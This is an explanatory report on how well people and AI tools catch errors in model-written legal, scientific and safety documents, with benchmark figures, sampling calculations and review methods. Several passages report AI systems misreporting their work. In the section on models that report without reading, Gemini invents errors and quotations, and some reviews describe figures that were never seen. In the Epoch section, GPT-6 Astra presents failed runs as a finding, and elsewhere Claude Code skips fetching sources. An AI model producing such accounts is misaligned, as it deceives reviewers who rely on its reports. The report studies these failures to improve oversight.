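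A checker's precision is the share of its warnings that are right. The *F1 score* combines precision with recall, the share of errors found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean of the two values is high only if both are high. For the GPT-5 agent, it is 2 × 0.408 × 0.844 / (0.408 + 0.844), or 55.0%.

| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, single answer | 36.9% | 58.2% | 45.2% |
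| GPT-5, agent with search | 40.8% | 84.4% | 55.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% |

Searching helped GPT-5 find many more errors, but most of its warnings were still wrong. Claude Code, a commercial agent from Anthropic, had the best F1 score because its warnings were right much more often. But F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, and a lawyer who fears sanctions may reasonably prefer a checker that misses fewer errors.

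Recall also varied widely by type of error.

| Planted error | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched name | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| False quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misreported ruling | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Page references are hard to check partly because commercial publishers control the page numbering. About 20% of the rulings the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. Closed databases also cause false warnings. The test included 132 genuine citations that searches of CourtListener did not find. The GPT-5 agent wrongly flagged 25% of them, Claude Code 11%, and an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash 66%. Canada has a free database with nearly complete coverage of rulings since 2001, so a failed search there is much better evidence that a recent case doesn't exist.

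Checking is also slow. The GPT-5 agent averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt, although a typical excerpt had only two citations. It reached its limit of 30 steps on almost 30% of excerpts, and it often repeated a search that had already failed. The longest brief in the researchers' collection has more than 1,000 citations.

### How many warnings would be right

A checker's precision depends on how common errors are. A quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite are false, but when Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 draft legal documents, only 6.57% of its citations were invented or mismatched. A checker working on those drafts would have fewer errors to find and more genuine citations to flag by mistake.

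The benchmark results give a rough estimate of how many false warnings each system raises. In 1,000 citations with the benchmark's mix, 246 are false and 754 are genuine. The GPT-5 agent finds 84.4% of the false ones, or 208. These make up 40.8% of its warnings, so it also raises about 301 false warnings, or 40 per 100 genuine citations. The same calculation gives 6 per 100 for Claude Code. The table applies these rates to 1,000 citations of which 6.57% are false.

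| | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| False citations found, out of 66 | 55 | 41 |
| False warnings | 373 | 60 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 13% | 41% |
| Share in the benchmark | 41% | 76% |

Both checkers still do better than chance. Of the 428 citations the GPT-5 agent flagged, 55 were false, while 428 citations picked at random would contain 28. Claude Code flagged 101 citations, of which 41 were false, compared with about 7 in a random selection of the same size.

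These numbers are approximate because some warnings concern a quotation or a ruling instead of a whole citation. The 6.57% includes only invented and mismatched citations, and the GPT-5 agent found all of those in the benchmark. But using 100% recall instead of 84.4% raises the share of correct warnings only to 15%. Real drafts also contain false quotations and misreported rulings, so more of the warnings would be correct. Far fewer would be correct in a brief that a careful lawyer wrote without a model.

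Checking scientific references has the same problem. *HALLMARK* tests checkers on 2,526 reference entries and looks only at bibliographic details, such as whether the title, authors and venue belong together. The independent checkers wrongly flagged between 4% and 70% of genuine references. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger calculate that if 2% of references were false, one in every six to ten warnings from the best checkers would be correct, and fewer than one in 35 from the worst. They point out that each warning is an accusation against a named author, and recommend treating it as a reason for a person to check the reference, not as a finding.

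More searching can increase false warnings. With access to three databases, GPT-5.1 caught 97% of the false references but also flagged 48% of the genuine ones. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although each database lacks many real papers. Without database access, it wrongly flagged 41% of older papers and 76% of papers from 2024 and 2025, which were too recent for its training data.

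A better design starts with an ordinary program that compares records, then sends the model only the references that the program can't settle. Two versions of this system caught 99% of false references and wrongly flagged just under 4% of genuine ones. If 2% of references were false, about a third of the warnings would be right. These results are probably a best case, because the researchers developed the program alongside the test.

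### Checking whether a source supports a claim

A model can be given the right source and still misjudge what it supports. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave 14 model configurations a passage of legal text and the material it cited. If the citation named a page, the model was given only that page. The models caught 93% to 100% of the errors when Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, but 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs when Verma changed only the page number.

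The models tended to accept a page because it discussed the same topic as the claim. Closed databases therefore only partly explain why checkers miss wrong page references. Some of the planted errors are debatable, since legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time, but debatable labels don't account for most of the misses in court opinions.

Newer models can offer a better trade-off between missed errors and false warnings. On the briefs, GPT-4o found 80% of the wrong pages but flagged half of the valid citations. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 83% and flagged 12%. Other recent models raise fewer false warnings but miss more errors. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, flagged 5% of valid citations but missed almost half of the wrong pages.

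Models from late 2026 still trade missed errors against false alarms. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked models whether each of 2,675 responses contained anything that the supplied source contradicted or didn't support. OpenAI's gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% of the bad responses but flagged 28.8% of the good ones. Perplexity's decision model missed 31.5% and flagged 3.2%. The two models were equally accurate when good and bad responses were given equal weight. But if 6.57% of responses were bad, about 19% of gpt-6-sol's warnings would be right, compared with 60% of Perplexity's.

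Giving an agent access to sources doesn't mean it will read them. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers, then ran twelve systems on them. On the astrophysics papers, Claude Code could fetch the cited articles but never did, and it found 27% of the citation errors. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, must retrieve each cited paper, and it found 47%. Compulsory retrieval gave no such advantage on the machine-learning papers, where the best systems found nearly 60%. The models had apparently learned enough of that literature to judge many citations from memory. They have probably learned as little about obscure court rulings and internal engineering documents as about the astrophysics literature, or even less.

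### Planted errors in scientific papers

To test how well models find errors of method and reasoning, Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Models quickly found all the errors in an initial set, so Litvak made the errors subtler and deleted some essential passages, such as a sentence explaining how researchers had calculated their main measure.

The best single system, GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning, caught 71 errors, and the worst, the commercial tool Reviewer3, caught 30. All the systems together caught 93. Refine.ink, another commercial tool, caught 57, including some that the general-purpose models missed. It cost about $50 per paper, compared with about 30 cents for GPT-5.5.

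Litvak did not measure false positives. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, of which only around seven matched planted errors. The others may include real weaknesses in the original papers and mistakes by the model, but an author or editor would have to read them all to find out.

Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms by running their systems on unaltered copies of the papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the warnings were clearly false. That looks far better than the citation results, but many of the warnings were general comments, such as a complaint that the methods and results don't match. Other models judged only 3% of these comments false. Precise mathematical objections were much less reliable, with 30% judged false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

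### Why pooling several systems helps

Pooling means collecting every error that any of several systems finds. Adding a system, like adding a second human reviewer, helps only if it misses different errors. Two systems that each catch 70% of errors together catch 91% if their misses are unrelated, but only 70% if they miss the same ones. Litvak ran each general-purpose model three times. Repeating a model found no additional errors, but combining different models raised the total number of errors found to 91.

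Different models still miss many of the same errors. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields and ran one reviewing program with six models. The best model caught 71.6% of the errors, and the six together caught 83.3%. If the models' misses had been unrelated, all six would have missed less than 1% of the errors, but they all missed 16.7%.

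Pooling also collects every system's false warnings. Users of the public version of the program that Nguyen and colleagues tested mostly liked its comments, but those who didn't complained mainly about false warnings and trivial points. Requiring two models to agree removes some false warnings but also loses errors that only one model finds. A firm checking a brief before filing may want the pooled list, while a conference that rejects papers for fabricated references needs both agreement between models and a human check.

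### Models that report without reading

A model can also produce a complete report on documents it hasn't properly read. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted spelling mistakes, reversed claims and absurd phrases in academic papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. The model found 3 of 6 errors when it checked papers one at a time, 18 of 30 in small batches, and only 4 of 144 in large batches.

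In the large batches, the model filled the requested table with page numbers, quotations and reasons for errors that did not exist. The reported errors included phrases such as "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster", which resemble the planted absurdities but appear in none of the papers. The output included no warning of trouble with the documents.

Parekh and colleagues link the collapse to batch size, but that explanation is doubtful. Each large batch had eight papers, only one more than a small batch in which the model found 15 of 21 errors. The model also had to fetch every paper from a web address, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have failed to open them. The study tested one model once per condition, which isn't enough to establish the cause. Whatever the cause, a simple text search would have exposed the invented errors, because each reported error is a claim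 that certain words appear in a certain document.

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) found similar behaviour in reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Half of the reviews that models wrote without seeing a paper's figures described them anyway. Alharbi also planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers. The two models caught 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check numbers and figures.

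The models' scores barely distinguished good papers from bad ones. Human reviewers gave an average of 3.4 out of 10 to clearly rejected papers and 6.8 to clearly accepted ones, but the models' averages for every group were between 7.0 and 8.1. The models gave higher scores and caught a smaller share of the errors when they could see the papers' figures. Alharbi used two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, so the detection rates are weak evidence about current systems. But they show that a model can write a plausible review and award a score without having checked the paper, so a high score shouldn't count as a check.

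### Older detection rates and newer models

Detection rates from 2025 are now mostly out of date. Parekh and colleagues cite SPOT, a 2025 test on published papers with errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction, in which no model found more than 21.1% of the errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports results on 29 of SPOT's equation and proof errors, from 26 mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of them in a single attempt, and Google's tool, which uses much more computation, found 89.7%. The comparison isn't exact because the newer test covers only one kind of error, but that probably doesn't explain such a large improvement.

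Real errors are harder to catch than planted ones. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) presents a reviewing system built on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. The system caught more than 70% of the contradictions planted in papers' main claims, but only 16% to 26% of the errors that had led researchers to withdraw their own papers, depending on how closely the review had to match the stated reason. Some planted contradictions were easier to spot because they didn't fit the sentences around them. Human raters judged this to be true of 34% of a sample. The withdrawn papers also came mostly from mathematics and physics, while the system was designed for machine-learning papers.

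*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a larger test with 717 real issues, most of them taken from corrections in later versions of preprints. Almost a third are overclaims, where a paper says more than it has shown. This is closer to what reviewers of briefs and safety documents need to find. But the scoring doesn't penalise extra reports, which favours GPT-6 Astra because it lists about 15 issues per paper, while the others list two to seven. The score doesn't measure how many of those 15 are worth an author's time.

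### What a check can clear, flag and miss

An automated check is most convincing when it finds a match in an independent record. If the software finds the case under the cited name and number, and a text search finds the quoted sentence in the ruling, a reviewer can reasonably stop checking those two points. The software's report should include the link and the passage so that a person can confirm them in seconds, because agents sometimes take shortcuts. When CourtListener had no entry for a Westlaw number, for example, Claude Code looked for the ruling's text instead, which could confirm the content but not the number.

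Software can also check some numbers by recalculating them. In the astrophysics papers, Claude Code found 91% of the planted numerical errors, partly by writing and running short programs. Such programs would catch percentages that don't add up or a total that doesn't match its table. The software would also need the design document to catch a leak limit that is wrong but consistent throughout the document it is checking.

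When a search finds no match for a citation, the software can only flag it. The software should also do no more than flag a claim that seems to go beyond its source, because a person has to read the passage to judge that. If the software raises no warning about how a document reports a ruling, that is weak evidence that the report is correct. Even the GPT-5 agent missed about one in six misreported rulings, and Claude Code missed a third.

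Checking a document against its sources doesn't catch every fault. CourtListener doesn't record whether a case is still good law, so an agent that relies on it can confirm a quotation from a ruling without finding that a later court overruled it. Omissions are even harder to catch, and every system missed the same seven in Litvak's test. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, along with the details of their advance registration. None of the systems asked about either. A checklist of expected contents might have prompted them to ask, and can also help human reviewers.

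## Review methods and what each can establish

Each review method establishes something different about a document, whether a person or a program carries it out. Confirming every citation in a brief, for example, may not show whether its argument is sound, and a reviewer can find the argument convincing without noticing that it cites an invented case.

| Method | Question it answers | Main cost | Errors it finds | Errors it passes |
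|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading for overall quality | Does the document make sense to someone who knows the field? | One reading | Contradictions, irrelevant passages, implausible values | Believable wrong numbers, invented sources |
| Scoring against a rubric | Does it meet the criteria for this type of document? | Writing the rubric, then one reading | Missing items that the rubric lists | Faults that no criterion covers |
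| Blind comparison | Do experts prefer it to a professional's work? | A second document, and a close reading of both | Work that is visibly worse than a professional's | Errors that graders don't notice |
| Source tracing | Does the cited passage support the claim? | Minutes per claim | Fabricated references, false quotations, unsupported claims | Errors in the source, omissions |
| Recalculation | Do the results follow from the inputs? | Minutes to days per result | Mistakes in arithmetic and method | Wrong inputs |
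| Independent analysis before seeing the draft | Would a competent person reach the same conclusion alone? | Up to the cost of the original work | Omissions, wrong conclusions | Mistakes that both analyses share, small factual errors |

### Overall reading and rubrics

Most reviewers read a document and judge whether it is good enough. This is quick, and an experienced reader can notice faults that a checklist might leave out. But reviewers using this method miss many errors that look normal. The primary care physicians in Biro's experiment reviewed drafts in roughly this way, and most missed the planted errors.

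A rubric makes the reading more systematic by setting the criteria in advance. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* describes how Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, scored AI agents on 322 real jobs. Expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job and labelled each one critical, important, optional or pitfall. A job counted as complete only if the agent met every critical criterion, so meeting easy criteria couldn't make up for missing a critical one.

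An average score can make work look much better than it is. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from their own jobs at Epoch AI, a research organisation, and marked the results as they would an employee's. The test covered six models and 11 tasks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task.

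A flawed finding could pass a loosely written rubric. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. That would have met a criterion that required only a clear finding.

Epoch tested newer models in November 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard for employees. The six included the two in the title, which lead Epoch's index of general capability. The tests are small, and the choice of tasks makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one attempt.

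### Blind comparison with professional work

The strongest evidence that model-written work can satisfy experts comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test made by OpenAI. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished work.

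For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation read the request and files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. In 2025, work by the best of seven models, Claude Opus 4.1, ranked equal to or above the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports much higher figures for later models: 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

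These seem to be the latest official results. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis runs a variant called GDPval-AA, in which Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points. This score is an Elo rating, which ranks models relative to each other, so it doesn't directly show how often experts would prefer the model's work to a professional's.

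The graders' preferences partly reflect correctness, because an expert with an hour and the reference files will notice many mistakes, but they also reflect style and layout. In the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first and did especially well on appearance, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. Prompting GPT-5 mainly to check its formatting raised its win rate by five percentage points. Graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, and some could probably guess which work came from a model, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Nobody planted errors in the work, so we don't know what share of errors the graders would have caught.

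Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts how serious GPT-5's failures were. Of the ratings given to work that had lost to a professional's, about 29% were "bad" or "catastrophic". About 3% were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis. In another 23%, the new expert thought the model's work was better. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so it lost at most 61%. Therefore, at most about 18% of all its work was bad or catastrophic (0.61 × 0.29), and at most about 2% was catastrophic.

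If GPT-5.5's failures were equally severe, the figures would be about 4% and 0.5%. Both estimates include only work that graders had already marked down, so a winning document with an unnoticed serious error counts as a success.

Another comparison with professional work, the Remote Labor Index, produced very different results. It uses freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators judged GPT-5.5's work at least as good as the professional's in 6.3% of projects, and Fable 5's in 15.8%.

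The type of task probably explains much of the gap. The Remote Labor Index includes many design and video projects, whereas GDPval uses self-contained office tasks with detailed instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the GDPval instructions to less than half their length, GPT-5 did worse.

Legal and technical documents could also differ from the GDPval average. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that win rates were lowest for plain text, at 22% for GPT-5 and 14% for Claude Opus 4.1. Fortune's *MIT finds AI mostly produces minimally sufficient work* (2026) describes research in which models had lower success rates on skilled legal and IT work. So GDPval is good evidence that experts often accept model-written work when the task is clear, but it doesn't give an error rate for briefs or safety analyses.

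GDPval also provides rare data on how long expert review takes. The professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do a task, and a grader took 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt. An expert who tries GPT-5 once, reviews the result and redoes the task when it isn't good enough works only 1.12 times as fast as one who does every task by hand. The same calculation with GPT-5.5's score, counting ties as acceptable, gives a speed-up of about 2.3 times, and reviewing takes up more than 60% of the remaining time. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation leaves out the consequences of catastrophic mistakes.

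### How many sources to trace

Source tracing deals with correctness more directly, but it takes time for every claim, so reviewers often check only a sample. Suppose 5 of a document's 100 references are false and a reviewer checks 10 at random. The sample misses all five only if they all fall among the 90 unchecked references. The chance of that is

90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98 × 87/97 × 86/96 = 0.58

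so the reviewer has about a 42% chance of finding at least one. If each check has only an 80% chance of recognising a false reference, the figure drops to about 35%.

To reach 95%, the reviewer has to check 45 references. The next table gives the same calculation for other numbers of false references, assuming each check is reliable.

| False references out of 100 | Chance that checking 10 finds at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
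|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 95 |
| 2 | 19% | 78 |
| 5 | 42% | 45 |
| 10 | 67% | 25 |
| 20 | 90% | 13 |

Sampling is therefore a good way to identify a very bad document but a poor way to show that a document is clean. If 24 of the 100 references were false, a random sample of ten would still contain no false ones about 5.5% of the time. Finding every false reference is also much harder than finding one. If five were false, a reviewer would have to check 99 of the 100 to have a 95% chance of catching all five.

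The sample has to be random, because the first ten references or the most familiar ones may be more reliable than the rest. Ranking claims by the model's confidence can guide extra checks, but it can't replace the random sample.

It makes sense to check every reference when the list is short, when a single false one could do serious harm, or when a sample has already turned one up. More generally, a check is worth its cost when

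chance that the claim is false × harm if nobody notices > cost of the check

Suppose a check takes ten minutes of a specialist's time at $100 an hour, or about $17, and 3% of claims are false. If the check catches every false claim, it pays for itself whenever an unnoticed error would cost more than about $560. An error in almost any claim that could change a court ruling or a reactor licence would cost more than that.

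### Recalculation and independent analysis

To recalculate a result, the reviewer repeats the calculation from the stated inputs with separate tools and compares the answers. This exposes arithmetic errors and wrongly applied formulas, but it can't expose a wrong input. An analyst who recalculates an accident dose from the leak limit of 10,500 in the Idaho draft will get the same wrong dose as the draft, so the reviewer should trace the inputs first. Likewise, anyone who recounted the failed runs in GPT-6 Astra's experiment would get 22% again, and the reviewer would have to ask why the runs had failed.

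In independent analysis, the reviewer works out an answer before opening the draft, then looks for differences. This is the best protection against anchoring on the draft and one of the few ways to notice an unusual omission, but it is slow. On GDPval's figures, doing a task takes almost four times as long as reviewing someone else's attempt. A quicker version is to write down only the expected conclusion, the main considerations and rough values for the most important numbers.

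Independent analysis may become more important as models improve. Mollick (2026), who used Fable 5.2 before its release, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that its remaining weaknesses are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". This is one person's impression, but it fits Epoch's observation that models now do worst on tasks that are open-ended or need judgement. If he is right, reviewers will find fewer problems through source tracing in documents from the newest models, and will have to look harder for poor judgements supported by real sources.

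### A worked review of one application

Suppose a company applies to run a small test reactor, and a model drafted much of the application. The application contains 300 checkable claims, 40 of which could change the decision. The hours in this table are made up for illustration and assume that each trace takes ten minutes.

| Step | Hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the expected hazards and a rough accident dose before opening the application | 6 | Partial evidence, from medical diagnosis |
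| List the claims that could change the decision | 3 | Reasoning alone |
| Trace all 40 of those claims to their sources | 6.7 | Evidence, mostly from tests of software |
| Have a second person trace them without seeing the first results | 6.7 | Reasoning alone |
| Recalculate the five most important results | 10 | Evidence from tests of software |
| Trace a random 53 of the other 260 claims | 8.8 | Mathematics |
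| Search for omissions with a checklist | 4 | Mostly reasoning |

The total is about 45 hours, compared with 50 for tracing all 300 claims once and doing nothing else.

The reviewer lists every claim that could change the decision if it were false. Some claims matter only because other numbers depend on them, so it helps to work backwards from the final results to the inputs. For example, the containment's leak limit would be on the list because the accident dose depends on it.

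The second trace is worth the extra time if the two people tend to miss different errors. With the earlier figures of 3% false claims and an 80% catch rate, one trace leaves about a 21% chance that at least one false claim among the 40 goes undetected. A second, independent trace cuts this to about 5%. The benefit will be smaller if both people misread the same confusing table.

If 5% of the other 260 claims are false, a sample of 53 has a 95% chance of including at least one false claim. The list of 100 references needed 45 checks for the same chance, so the necessary sample grows slowly with the length of the document. The reviewer should decide beforehand what to do if the sample contains a false claim. Checking the remaining 207 claims would take almost 35 hours, so it may be fairer to send the application back and have the company check them.

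The checklist for omissions combines the regulator's list of required contents, which helps find missing standard items, with the hazards the reviewer wrote down at the start, which may reveal omissions specific to this reactor.

Throughout the review, each person records which claims they checked, which passage they compared each claim with, and what they found. They also mark the claims that nobody checked. Before the Lexos brief was filed, such a record would have shown that none of its five signers had checked the citations.

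The evidence for these steps is uneven. Source tracing exposed the wrong leak limit at Idaho, and both tracing and recalculation helped software find planted errors in the astrophysics papers. The evidence for forming a view first is mixed, since the dermatology physicians did so and some still gave up right answers when the model disagreed. The main evidence for the checklist is that every system missed the planted omissions in Litvak's test, but nobody tried a checklist there.

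No trial seems to have tested the whole sequence. A useful one would plant errors in several applications, then compare reviewers who follow these steps with reviewers who spend the same 45 hours however they like.

### Disclosure of AI use

Some applicants and authors disclose that they used AI, but a reviewer learns less from this than from a record of checks. Patwardhan and colleagues disclose that they used models "to help with our literature review and with tweaking language in the paper". This gives a reader a reason to look at the references, but doesn't show whether anyone opened the cited sources. A promise of verification isn't enough either, since the letter refusing Kémy Adé's application reportedly included one and still listed invented job duties.

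Disclosure helps a reviewer decide where to look and how seriously to take a warning. About 41% of Claude Code's warnings would be correct in a document with the same error rate as the GPT-5.1 drafts, but only about 5% would be correct in a document where 0.5% of the citations are false.

A missing disclosure is much weaker evidence. More than a fifth of the surveyed ICML reviewers under the ban admitted anonymously that they had broken it, and people who break a rule are unlikely to say so in a signed document. People are more open about AI use where it is acceptable. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that biologists now acknowledge language models almost as often as specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes.

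As more people use models, simply stating that AI was used will do less to distinguish documents. Such a statement can also refer to anything from corrected spelling to a generated hazard analysis. A more useful disclosure would name the model, the sections it drafted and the sources it had, so that a reviewer could start by tracing those sections to their sources. But if disclosure mainly brings suspicion, people have a reason not to disclose. Duties to verify citations, like those proposed in California and Texas, avoid that problem because they apply whether or not a model wrote the text.

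## Whether polished text replaces checked analysis

Reviewers often trust a document more when it is well written. This made sense when writing well took effort, because people who took care over their prose had probably taken care over their analysis too. Language models now let people produce fluent text with almost no effort.

The worry that polished text is replacing checked analysis combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that readers can no longer infer from good prose that someone did the analysis, and the second is that writers are doing less analysis.

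### How much good writing reveals

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. Here the evidence is polish and the belief is that the applicant did the analysis:

P(analysis | polish) = P(analysis) × P(polish | analysis) / P(polish)

Suppose 60% of applicants did the analysis, and 90% of their documents are polished, compared with 20% of the other applicants' documents. After a language model becomes available, 90% of the documents in both groups are polished. The table gives the numbers for 100 applications.

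| | Polished | Unpolished |
|---|---|---|
| Before: analysis done | 54 | 6 |
| Before: no analysis | 8 | 32 |
| After: analysis done | 54 | 6 |
| After: no analysis | 36 | 4 |

Before the change, 54 of the 62 polished applications (87%) had analysis behind them. Afterwards, 54 of the 90 polished applications (60%) did. That is the same as the share among all applicants, so readers can no longer use polish to judge whether an applicant did the analysis. The amount of analysis in the example did not fall, but applicants who skipped it can now write as well as the others.

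This matters most to a reviewer who uses polish to decide which applications to examine closely. A reviewer who closely examined only the unpolished applications would once have read 38, including 32 of the 40 that had no analysis. The same reviewer would now read 10, including only 4 of the 40.

Easier drafting could also lower the share of applications that contain analysis below 60%, by attracting people who would never have applied if they had to write the application themselves. If 50 more applications arrive without analysis, only 60 of the 150 have any, and a polished one has a 40% chance of containing it.

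*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses the economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling to explain why writing carried information before language models. A signal works when it is easier to produce for people who have the quality that readers care about. An engineer who understands an accident analysis can explain it clearly in an afternoon, while one who doesn't will struggle. A language model reduces the effort for both to about the same low level.

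### Writing quality and the merit of papers

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the claim about readers on 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from three large archives, dated January 2018 to June 2024. To identify papers that a model had probably helped write, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then looked for the rewrites' word patterns in later abstracts.

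The study measured writing complexity with a readability formula that counts long sentences and long words as more complex. It used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a rough measure of a paper's merit. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in papers without signs of language-model use, but with a lower chance in papers with those signs. The same pattern held for promotional language, and for reviewers' scores on 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference.

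In the worked example, polish only stopped being informative, but here the relationship reversed. That could happen if people who did the analysis now polish their text less than people who didn't. If 70% of the first group's applications and 90% of the second group's were polished, only 54% of polished applications would have analysis behind them, slightly less than the share among all applications.

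The evidence is correlational, and there are other explanations. Reviewers may mark down prose that sounds machine-written, whatever the paper contains, or authors may use a model most heavily when they are in a hurry. Complexity is also a questionable measure of polish, since many editors would consider long sentences a fault. The evidence also covers only models from 2024 or earlier.

The results support the claim that writing has become a worse guide to merit. But model-assisted papers didn't benefit from complex prose, which suggests that reviewers weren't relying on it blindly. Even reviewers who discount the prose can miss specific errors, such as the fabricated references in published medical papers.

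### Cover letters and hiring

Galdin and Silbert had better data on effort. They studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off tasks and workers apply with a short proposal and a price. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and the site's click records to measure how long the worker had spent on the proposal.

Before language models were common, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored than average raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as a $26 price cut, in a market where prices ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because better-tailored proposals took more effort, and that effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

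In April 2023 the site introduced an AI tool that writes proposals. The tool's better-tailored proposals tended to have taken less effort. As language models spread, tailoring stopped predicting whether hired workers would finish the job, and employers became much less willing to pay for tailoring.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert built a mathematical model of the earlier market and removed the proposals from it. In this simulated market, where employers learn nothing from writing, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers lost almost nothing because they paid lower wages, but a regulator who receives a poor safety analysis has no similar compensation.

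Readers in the worked example are misled only if they still believe that 87% of polished applications have analysis behind them when the figure has fallen to 60%. Employers seem to have adjusted well. An employer who hires for a small coding job soon finds out whether the code works, and can learn to ignore the proposal. A reviewer who approves a reactor document or an asylum refusal may learn of a mistake only years later, or never, so there is less reason to expect reviewers to adjust in the same way.

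### When editing changes the claims

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found that models polishing a text also change what it claims. They used 86 student essays on self-driving cars written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each draft, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the drafts and comments to three models, asked for five kinds of edit, and compared the results with the students' own revisions.

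The researchers converted each essay into numbers that represent its meaning, then measured how much editing changed those numbers. The students' revisions made small shifts in various directions, while the models made larger shifts, mostly in one direction. The models' versions also tended to be more favourable to self-driving cars. The models' shifts were largest when they completed or expanded an essay, but occurred even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections.

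In one of those grammar edits, the student had written that "perhaps" America is not ready for self-driving cars, because the perks don't outweigh the cons. Claude Haiku removed "perhaps" and reversed the reason, so that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits. A careful reader might notice that the new reason argues against the conclusion, but would have to compare the two versions to see that "perhaps" was missing.

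The measurements probably exaggerate the change in meaning, because the numbers for each essay also reflect its wording and style, and because some experts asked for changes of content in their comments, which conflicts with an instruction to correct only grammar. All three models were small, cheap versions. The examples show that an edit can reverse a claim, but not how often this happens.

In a second experiment, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o-mini. About half of those 55 let the model write much of the text, and the share of neutral essays was 69% higher among them than among people without the model. Those who used it only for information or advice wrote essays much like those of people without it. Participants chose how much to use the model, so people without a strong opinion may have relied on it more.

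Even when the analysis hasn't been skipped, polishing the text can change what it reports. For example, an engineer could do the analysis, write that a valve "should" close within two seconds, ask a language model to check the grammar, and sign a document in which "should" has become "will". The analysis would be sound, but the document would no longer report it correctly. Comparing the edited version with the original line by line would catch the change and take little effort.

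Abdulhai and colleagues also examined about 75,000 reviews for ICLR 2026, of which a detection company had classified 21% as machine-written. They chose roughly 9,000 papers that had one human-written and one machine-written review. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity, while the machine-written reviews were more than twice as likely to mention reproducibility.

The average score was 4.43 in the machine-written reviews and 4.13 in the human ones. Subtracting one from the other gives a gap of 0.30 points, or about 7%. The abstract describes the gap as "a full point", which is more than three times the actual figure, and the results section describes it as 10%.

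Both groups reviewed the same papers, so differences between papers can't explain the gap, though reviewers who let a model write for them may differ from those who don't. Kim and colleagues found almost no difference in scores between the two policies in their ICML experiment, but even the more permissive policy banned machine-written reviews, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

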